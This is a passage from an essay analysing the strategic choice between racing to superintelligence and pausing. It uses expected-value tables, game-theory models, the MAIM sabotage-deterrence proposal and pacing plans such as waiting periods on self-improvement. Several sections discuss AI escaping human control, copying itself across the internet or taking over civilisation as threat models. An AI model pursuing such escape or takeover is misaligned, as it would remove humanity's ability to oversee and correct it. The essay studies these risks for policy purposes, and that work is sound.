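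A jump of this kind makes control harder because safety methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a system many times more capable, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Military use adds to the difficulty because an AI meant to defeat other armies would probably pursue goals on its own, whereas a nuclear weapon needs people to operate it.

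Katzke and Futerman write that such a pace would make it "extremely difficult" to develop control methods. In their shorter version, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they write "nearly impossible" but give no new evidence for the stronger wording. Their argument supports only a weaker claim, that fast growth makes loss of control more likely than slow growth would.

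Some supporters of racing accept much of this. In *The free world must prevail*, part of the "Situational Awareness" series, Aschenbrenner warns that the greatest risks come from a tight race through an intelligence explosion, which is why he wants a comfortable lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival facing certain defeat would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories. They see only three situations in which it might not:

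- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing and there is little reason to race against it.
- The rival does not know how far the project has got, but a project this large would be very hard to hide.
- The rival thinks it can still win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If the rival can steal the leader's models, the lead disappears, but if it can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

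### What happens when people mix two worlds

An example with invented numbers shows why the link matters. As in the earlier example, the chance of winning is 80% under racing and 30% under restraint, and restraint carries a 5% risk of losing control. If AI is decisive, domination might be worth only 0.1 and racing carry a 50% risk of losing control. If AI is not decisive, domination might be worth 0.8 and racing carry a 10% risk.

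| Assumptions | d | Risk under racing | Break-even risk | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is decisive | 0.1 | 50% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| AI is not decisive | 0.8 | 10% | 15% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Decisive stakes, non-decisive risk | 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Non-decisive stakes, decisive risk | 0.8 | 50% | 15% | 0.48 | 0.82 |

Racing comes out slightly ahead of restraint whether or not AI is decisive, by 7 percentage points of risk if it is and 5 if it isn't. But someone who describes a rival's victory as the end of freedom and puts the risk of losing control at 10% is combining the stakes of the first case with the risk of the second. This makes racing seem to be ahead by 47 points, which is far too much in either case. Supporters of restraint can make the opposite mistake by combining a 50% risk with the claim that life under the rival would be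 tolerable.

A person who doesn't know whether AI will be decisive should compare the policies both in a world where it is and in one where it isn't, then weight the results by the probability of each world. At even odds, and if the two worlds are scored on the same scale, racing is ahead by about 0.05. No other odds would make its lead much larger.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States decides to build superintelligence. It is 90% confident that it can control the system, which leaves a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. But if superintelligence is powerful enough to make a Chinese victory that terrible, then by their argument, the government has reason to doubt its 10% estimate. If the risk of losing control is above 20%, it should hold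 back.

The table keeps the risk of losing control under restraint at 5% in both worlds. This assumption favors restraint, because very fast growth would make the rival's AI harder to control too. If restraint carried a 30% risk in the decisive world, the break-even risk would rise to 68%, and racing would be ahead by 18 points instead of 7. The link between a bigger prize and a bigger risk therefore counts against racing only to the extent that racing adds to the risk.

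Another correction favours restraint. Katzke and Futerman stress that losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would be worse, as well as more likely. The worse loss of control is, the higher d is. Suppose that, on some common scale, domination is worth 10 and a controlled win 100. If the value of loss of control falls from 0 to −20, d rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and the break-even risk falls to 47%, so a 50% risk is too high. Either correction is larger than racing's lead in the table, so that lead is not a reason to race.

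### Domination without an explosive jump

If a state could dominate others through slow economic growth, the stakes could be high without the dangers of a sudden jump. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tests this possibility with a model of two competing economies. The leading economy uses AI more widely and learns from the experience, which improves its AI and makes further adoption easier. The extra income pays for more computing hardware.

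Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance. In one scenario, AI workers are no more productive than human ones and technological leads fade quickly, yet over 20 years the leader pulls about as far ahead as it does in an explosion. Between 39% and 62% of all the simulations ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's, depending on the length of the initial lead and how fast investment could adjust. Sytsma deliberately tried a very wide range of assumptions, some of which include an explosion, so these percentages are not forecasts.

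Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could come to dominate without military aggression. If AI can do most work, a country can turn output into more AI labour, which produces more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, so an early lead would keep widening. The leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and more than half together with its allies. An AI boom comparable to Britain's Industrial Revolution might raise the US share alone to about 70%.

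The main obstacle is that other countries can copy new technology, and American companies would compete to sell it to them. Forethought thinks domination by this route would take a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Domination would also require output to double every couple of years, which is still extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

These slower routes weaken the link between prize and risk, since people would have years to learn how to control the AI. They also make it less urgent to build the most advanced AI first. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or prevent the slower kinds of dominance, especially by acting early, but usually cannot stop an intelligence explosion once it has started. A state that paused its most advanced models could still build factories and put existing AI to work. If doing so raised its chance of winning under restraint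 from 30% to 70%, the break-even risk with d at 0.1 would fall from 57% to 15%.

Sytsma's model also assumes that people can use AI reliably and never lose control of it. It therefore shows how the stakes could be high without an explosion, but it can't be used to estimate how low the risk of losing control would be in that case.

### A capable but obedient system

AI might also improve very quickly and still do what its makers want. Perhaps control is easier than many researchers fear, or each generation of AI could develop the next generation's safeguards as quickly as its abilities. In that case, a decisive prize would come with a low risk of losing control, and weighing 10% against 57% would not be a mistake.

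If AI is obedient, losing the race could be worse, because the rival's AI would obey the rival. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, evidence that AI won't take over by itself could make it more likely that people will use it to cause a catastrophe. A supporter of racing who expects obedient AI can therefore consistently believe that the stakes are high and the risk of losing control is low.

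This is the best reply to *The Manhattan Trap*, and the only objection here that both weakens the link and strengthens the case for racing. But it requires confidence that control would survive the jump, and good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence of that. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned AIs. A race makes such competition more likely.

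### Would the winner be far enough ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Supporters of racing often seem to assume that an AI at some level of capability would overwhelm anything even one level below it. Progress may be more continuous, so that a state needs an AI at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. A lead that large would be hard to get and hard to keep:

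- Building a better model may get harder as developers add computing power and data, while followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs.
- On a scale of cybersecurity from 1 to 5, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would protect a model against the best-resourced state hackers.
- A state that feared domination could sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.
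- Slow progress in robotics could hold back the production of drones and other weapons, which the winner would still need in large numbers.

These doubts make a decisive advantage less likely, which raises d and weakens the case for racing, but they don't affect the link between stakes and risk. Another of their objections relies on that link. Even if an intelligence explosion created an AI far ahead of all others, the speed of the change would make it harder for any state to stay in charge of it. The AI might be able to dominate the world without any country being able to use it to do so.

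The sudden jump may be unlikely where AI has to invent things in the physical world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the remaining problems are easy, greater intelligence adds little, speeding up progress only 1.8 times in one modelled scenario. If they are hard, the AI has to test many possibilities, and physical experiments take time no matter how intelligent it is. This makes a sudden breakthrough in weapons less plausible, but the argument applies less to cyberattacks, which need far fewer physical experiments.

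### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Katzke and Futerman recognise that a decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this, and explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, for example, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. Fearon goes further and argues that without realistic tests, even a superintelligence could not know how reliable each step was. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks.

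A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because states can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. They could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon also doubts that economic dominance would allow conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If the same is true of larger nuclear powers, the slow routes to economic dominance are less frightening than they look, at least for countries with nuclear weapons.

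Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He also doubts whether it is useful to define a superintelligence whose abilities we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their reply shows that Fearon cannot rule out a decisive advantage, but not that one is likely. His chapter still gives a state with a secure nuclear arsenal a good reason to raise its estimate of d, and so accept less risk in a race.

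It does not give that state a reason to lower its estimate of p by as much, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI acting on its own. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities and lives to lose, which might not be true of an AI that had copied itself across the internet. Mateusz argues more broadly that AI might be able to take over or destabilise civilisation without being able to put one country reliably in charge of the others. Either outcome requires a powerful AI, but a state can use AI to dominate others only if the AI is also obedient.

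A decisive prize therefore suggests a high risk of losing control, but the risk can also be high when the prize is modest. In our example, if AI is not decisive but racing carries a 30% risk, restraint is clearly better than racing, by 0.82 to 0.67.

People can also create that risk by believing in a prize that does not exist. Rendall and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that a government might attack a rival's AI project for fear of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

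## When the rival state is weighing the same two dangers

A rival government also has to choose between a greater risk of domination and a greater risk of losing control, and its choice depends partly on what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, can identify which pairs of choices are stable. In a stable pair, called a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

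### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they stay silent than if they betray each other.

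*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear version. Building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has them while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A should build regardless of what B does. If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining, and if B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. B reasons in the same way, so both build and get −1, when they could have had 0 if both had refrained. Promising to refrain wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

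Using the weapons is a different game. Suppose each side could retaliate after an attack, but striking first would weaken the retaliation.

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Striking now makes sense only against a rival that is about to strike. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Peace and mutual attack are both stable, and both sides prefer peace. Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a "trust dilemma", another name for the same game.

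If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a joint pause will collapse unless something punishes cheating. If it is a stag hunt, each side will keep to a pause as long as it expects the other to.

### When a joint pause becomes stable

In the essay's model of the AI race, nothing changes if neither state builds superintelligence, and both get 0. A state that races alone always finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first loses control with probability p, and loss of control is equally bad for both states. In the table, winning is worth 1, losing to the rival −1, and loss of control −9. At a p of 5%, for example, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.50.

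| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if p is 5% | A's payoff if p is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Pause | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pause | Race | −1.40 | −2.20 |
| Race | Race | −0.45 | −1.35 |

With a 5% risk, A gains by racing while B pauses, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 15% risk, A would lose by doing so, and the game becomes a stag hunt. It changes at the point where racing alone is worth nothing:

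p = Win / (Win + size of Doom).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable at any risk above 10%.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without using it, Ash wrote, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and a rival that finishes second has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. By the essay's formula, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks doom is only as bad as winning is good. Deterrence doesn't require retaliation either, because each side is deterred by the risk from its own AI. Some scientists who built the atomic bomb feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that the chance was small, but if it had been high enough, no state would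 have wanted to build the bomb first.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. A government considering breaking a joint pause compares a world where nobody builds superintelligence with one where it races alone. It cannot lose to a rival that has stopped, so fear of losing gives it no reason to cheat.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because the temptation to break it and reach superintelligence first would be too great. In the essay's model, only a government that puts p below 10% is tempted, but one such government is enough to ruin the pause. If Washington puts p at 5% and Beijing puts it at 15%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race too. The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. But they run companies rather than governments,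 and Trump has dismissed such warnings.

A state that is strongly favoured to win may prefer a race to a pause when the risk is low. At a p of 5%, a state with an 80% chance of winning would get 0.12 from a race between the two, compared with 0 from a pause. Once p passes 10%, it would no longer prefer to race, because even certain victory would not be worth the risk.

### How sure each side must be

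Above the threshold, fear of domination matters again because the other side might not keep its word. Suppose p is 15% and A thinks there is a probability x that B will pause. Pausing is worth (1 − x) × (−2.20) to A, and racing is worth x × (−0.50) + (1 − x) × (−1.35). They are equal when

x = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50) = 63%.

A loses 0.85 by pausing when B races, and 0.50 by racing when B pauses. If being dominated is worth −5 instead of −1, the first loss rises to 2.55 and the second stays the same, so A needs to be 84% sure that B will pause before pausing is the better choice.

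The table gives the confidence needed at other levels of risk. The domination values d are on the usual scale.

| p | Losing worth −1 (d = 0.8) | Losing worth −5 (d = 0.4) | Losing worth −19 (d = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% | 94% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% | 56% |

The last column describes a government that would rather lose control of AI than live under its rival. Under the single-state break-even formula, such a government may have reason to race at any level of risk. It could still join a pause, since nobody would dominate it if both sides stopped, but at a p of 15% it would have to be almost certain that its rival had stopped.

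Each side also has to trust the other. Washington might need only 63% confidence before pausing, but if it believes that Beijing needs 84% and doubts that Beijing has it, Washington should expect Beijing to race. Each side therefore has a practical interest in reducing the other's fear of defeat. American talk of "absolute global dominance" increases that fear, which raises the confidence Beijing would need before pausing.

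Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, however, restraint is rational only if each state is confident enough that the other will also hold back, and the Trump-Xi talks have so far produced no promise to slow down that either side could verify.

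Even imperfect inspections can make up for missing trust. If A has a 50% chance of catching B cheating early enough to restart the race on equal terms, A loses half as much on average by pausing when B races. The confidence it needs then falls from 63% to 46%, or from 84% to 72% if losing is worth −5. With an 80% chance of catching B in time, A needs only 25% or 50%. These figures assume that restarting is quick. A government that had closed its laboratories and let its researchers go would need more confidence.

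Every additional developer makes a pause harder to trust. A government that was 90% sure each of five rivals would stop, and treated their decisions as independent, could be only 59% sure that all five would.

One side could also pause first and see whether the other follows. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes this for companies. A company would stop frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. If a state did the same, its rival would no longer have to guess whether it was willing to stop.

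### Why racing is always the best reply to a racer

In the essay's model, pausing while the rival races is always a mistake. At a p of 15%, pausing is worth −2.20, compared with −1.35 for racing. Pausing is worse because the model assumes that the chance of doom is the same whether one state races or both do (q equals p, in our earlier terms). The first superintelligence is assumed to defeat or prevent all later ones, so only the winner's mistakes matter. A state that stops alone therefore gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

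A discussion below the essay covers the case where the loser's AI can also cause doom. If each of two racing projects has an independent 15% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 28%. With losing worth −1, the value of racing against a rival that also races falls to −2.50. Pausing is still worth −2.20, so a state should pause whatever its rival does, and no longer needs to trust it. If losing is worth −5, however, racing is worth −3.94 and pausing −5.60, so racing is again the better choice against a rival that races.

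### A pause that still leaves a winner

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is a delay in which each state makes its AI safe, and one of them still wins in the end. The model does not always favour a pause, although two of its seven creators are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

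Besides the winner's advantage W and the cost of catastrophe C, which we converted to d earlier, the model has three variables:

- Δ, the capability gap, measures how far one state is ahead.
- σ, the uncertainty, measures how far luck can outweigh ability.
- s, the safety level, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe.

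If both states follow the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − s) / σ. With σ at 0.2, B is 0.75 and the odds roughly double. A state level with its rival therefore raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68% by racing alone and lowers it to 32% by pausing alone.

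Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W × R × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1,

and should pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ W × R × s × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

For equal states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with a σ of 0.2, a state should join a pause if loss of control would be at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe win would be good, which is a d of about 0.43. It should pause alone if that ratio is at least 2.16, which is the d of 0.68 given earlier.

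Converting to d also simplifies the formulas, because W and C disappear:

joint pause: d ≥ 1 − (1 − s) / [R × (1 − e^(−B))]

pause alone: d ≥ 1 − (1 − s) / [R × s × (e^B − 1)].

Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. On our scale, this is because domination becomes less bad, which raises d without changing the thresholds.

They sort the possible results into four "strategic worlds" by which outcomes are stable. The table gives the range of d that produces each world, first when the states are equal and then when one leads and would win 73% of the time if both followed the same policy. It assumes both states have the same d.

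| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.43 | Below 0.41 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 0.43 to 0.68 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 0.68 | Above 0.61 |

In this example, the two sides face a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, only when they are close. Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 64%, the leader has good reason to pause, but the follower would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. Better diplomacy would not solve that problem.

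For equal states, the confidence needed to pause in the Trust world falls quickly as d rises. A state with a d of 0.5 must be about 70% sure that its rival will pause, but one with a d of 0.67 must be only about 5% sure. Once d passes about 0.68, the state needs no confidence, because pausing alone does some good in this model. A state that pauses while its rival races still has a 32% chance of winning safely, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 10% instead of 15%.

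In the essay's model, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so how bad losing would be does not affect whether a state should break a pause that its rival is keeping. In this model, a state that keeps to the pause may still lose after it ends, so the worse losing would be, the more tempting it is to cheat. An agreement to slow down may therefore be harder to keep than an agreement to stop, at least for states that fear domination more than anything else.

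The thresholds depend heavily on how much luck matters. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.2, racing alone raises an equal state's chance of winning to 82%, and the thresholds rise to a d of 0.61 for a joint pause and 0.90 for pausing alone. One side always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, so σ affects only which side wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

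If the risk from racing doubles to 30%, the threshold for a joint pause falls from 0.43 to 0.23, but the threshold for pausing alone rises from 0.68 to 0.75. The second threshold rises because all the safety a racer gives up becomes extra speed in the model, so a more reckless rival is also a faster one. In reality, some recklessness might gain a developer very little time. Waiting also makes AI completely safe in the model, which may not be true in practice.

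The model also has states decide only once. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a race that unfolds over time, a state might pause until more safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival. They add that a party facing an election may make choices that do not serve its country in the long run.

### Does it help that states choose again and again?

Abraham and colleagues at RAND compare a normal pace of development with an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. They assume that exactly one of two equal countries will develop AGI. That country gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, regardless of which one develops AGI. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below 50%, of being the one to develop AGI.

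Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states accelerate. If the cost is larger, it is a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 30%. The gain is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If c is 1, both countries will accelerate. If c is 2, both can keep to the normal pace, provided each is at least 1.2 / 2 = 60% sure that the other will. The more a country fears domination, the lower B is. If finishing second were worth 1 instead of 4, the gain would be 1.8 and each country would have to be 90% sure. As in the essay, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the rival has already imposed c on both of them.

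In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. They also earn something from ordinary AI progress in each round. If AGI has a chance h of arriving in any round, the normal pace is stable when

[h / (1 − h)] × (gain − c) < interim advantage,

where the interim advantage is how much more a country earns per round by keeping to the normal pace than by accelerating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with the gain at 1.2 and c at 1, an interim advantage of just over 0.02 is enough to prevent a race if h is 10%. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, as long as patience pays in the meantime.

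Patience may not be the better choice, however, because faster development brings new products and military uses sooner. If accelerating yields 0.1 *more* per round, the result reverses. With c at 2, the normal pace is stable when h is 20% but not when it is 10%. With this gain from accelerating, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, because countries have more time to benefit from speed and the catastrophe seems further away. The model also assumes that accelerating affects who builds AGI first but not when it arrives, which leaves out one of the main objections to racing.

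Countries can also punish cheating. In one version, both keep to the normal pace until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This deters cheating only if the other side notices it and AGI does not arrive before the punishment begins. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider it essential that countries can verify each other's behaviour.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about repeated choices. It models the United States and China as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds AI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. But when the model includes the growing risks of misuse,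 misalignment and proliferation, which threaten both countries, it could become worthwhile for them to cooperate to stop the spread of dangerous AI.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The best-known proposal for using sabotage to keep the peace is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It starts from the fact that a rival racing to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and become a state that may be strong enough to dominate or destroy others. A government can therefore want to stop the project without knowing which will happen or agreeing with its allies about which would be worse.

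Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to disable any project that seemed close to giving a rival total dominance, starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to do this anyway and that it is safer to agree on warnings, limits and inspections beforehand.

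In the essay's model, the ability to stop a rival's project can substitute for trust, because a successful attack leaves a state where it would have been if its rival had paused. If we ignore the downsides of an attack, a state that needs to be 63% sure its rival will pause could itself pause with no trust at all, as long as it had a 63% chance of stopping the rival's project. A combination of the two could also be enough. If a state is 40% confident that its rival will pause and has a 40% chance of stopping the project if the rival cheats, the chance that the rival either pauses or is stopped is 64%.

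The main doubt is whether the threat is believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks it would be hard to know when to attack, because there is no obvious point at which AI development becomes intolerable and intelligence about the rival's progress may be poor. If a state waits too long, the rival's AI may be able to prevent the attack. If both sides fear this, each will watch the other, ready to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop progress.

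Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable red line, the point at which AI carries out AI research without human involvement. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, which would leave time to respond. The largest data centres are also hard to hide or protect, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

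This answers the objection about vagueness better than the one about timing. Everyone can see when a power grid has failed, but the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them happens inside laboratories, and probably gradually. Anthropic has kept much of the best evidence about its own progress from the public, so a foreign government would have to depend on spies or inspectors. If superintelligence came only weeks after the red line was crossed, even accurate reports from them might arrive too late.

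Other critics argue that the threat may not deter a determined racer, because having its project destroyed would leave it about as well off as giving the project up. At a p of 5% in the essay's model, racing alone is worth 0.50, while a project that a rival has stopped is worth 0, the same as pausing. A state would therefore lose nothing by trying unless the attempt itself carried a penalty. If that penalty were 0.1, sabotage would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to make racing worse than pausing. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting such a response would race regardless. Even if one did, they argue, protecting its project would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

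Mazarr also objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM depends on pre-emption, but consider this a difference in method, not a flaw.

Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch them closely, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to harm with AI. In the stag hunt, this would make losing less frightening. If it raised the value of losing from −5 to −1, each side could pause at 63% confidence instead of 84%, without anyone threatening war. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give countries time to adapt. If it arrived in a sudden jump, these defences might not be ready, and a promise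 not to attack would be hardest to keep.

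## Slowing down while ahead

A state with a lead can slow down without stopping. If it is a year ahead of its rival, it can spend some months of that year testing its models, fixing security holes and working on alignment, and still hope to finish first. Each month spent this way lowers the risk of losing control but gives the rival time to catch up, so the state has to decide how many months to use.

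### How long to delay

The earlier formula for the value of racing also gives the value of a delay, with p and a now depending on how long the state waits:

value = (1 − p) × [a + (1 − a)d].

Delay raises the chance of keeping control, 1 − p, but as long as d is below 1, it lowers the value of the outcome given control, the part in brackets. Because the formula multiplies the two, a state should keep delaying while the next short delay raises that chance by a larger percentage than it lowers that value.

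The table uses invented numbers and a d of 0.3. The risk of losing control is 30% with no delay, 20% with a six-month delay and 17% with a twelve-month delay. If the builder keeps control, the chance of winning falls from 80% to 70% and then to 55% for the same delays.

| Delay | Controlled win | Rival domination | Loss of control | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 14% | 30% | 0.70 × 0.86 = 0.602 |
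| Six months | 56% | 24% | 20% | 0.80 × 0.79 = 0.632 |
| Twelve months | 46% | 37% | 17% | 0.83 × 0.685 = 0.569 |

The first six months raise the chance of keeping control by 14% and lower the value given control by 8%, so they are worth taking. The next six months raise the chance of keeping control by only 4% and lower the value given control by 13%. Six months is therefore the best of the three options, though four or eight might be better still. It also beats full restraint, which was worth 0.48 in the earlier example with the same d.

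The example assumes that researchers fix the easiest problems first, so each additional month of delay adds less safety. It also assumes that each month raises the risk of rival domination by more as the rival gets closer.

Delaying by six months leaves the chance of a controlled win unchanged but moves ten percentage points of risk from loss of control to domination. Anyone with a d above 0 should accept that exchange, even if they think domination would be only slightly better than losing control. A twelve-month delay is best when d is above about 0.78, and someone with a negative d should not delay at all.

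### Aschenbrenner's margin and Amodei's pacing plan

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wanted a lead of this kind, long enough for the United States to give up part of it for alignment work at the most dangerous stage. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety. He thought export controls were the best way to create the lead, but admitted that the plan might be futile. He also agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down.

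His September 2026 plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
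3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes this as the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures, but calls the measures modest.

In November Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. It would also set capability thresholds that a model could cross only with matching improvements in safety and security.

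The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei aims to prevent self-improvement without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which safety and security teams can still use the new model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more.

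To give a waiting period a clear starting point, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. It would still be allowed to keep training the model, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

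### How much time the waiting periods would buy

The waiting periods would add much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay for the AI Futures Project, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes a similar calculation for superintelligence.

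| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
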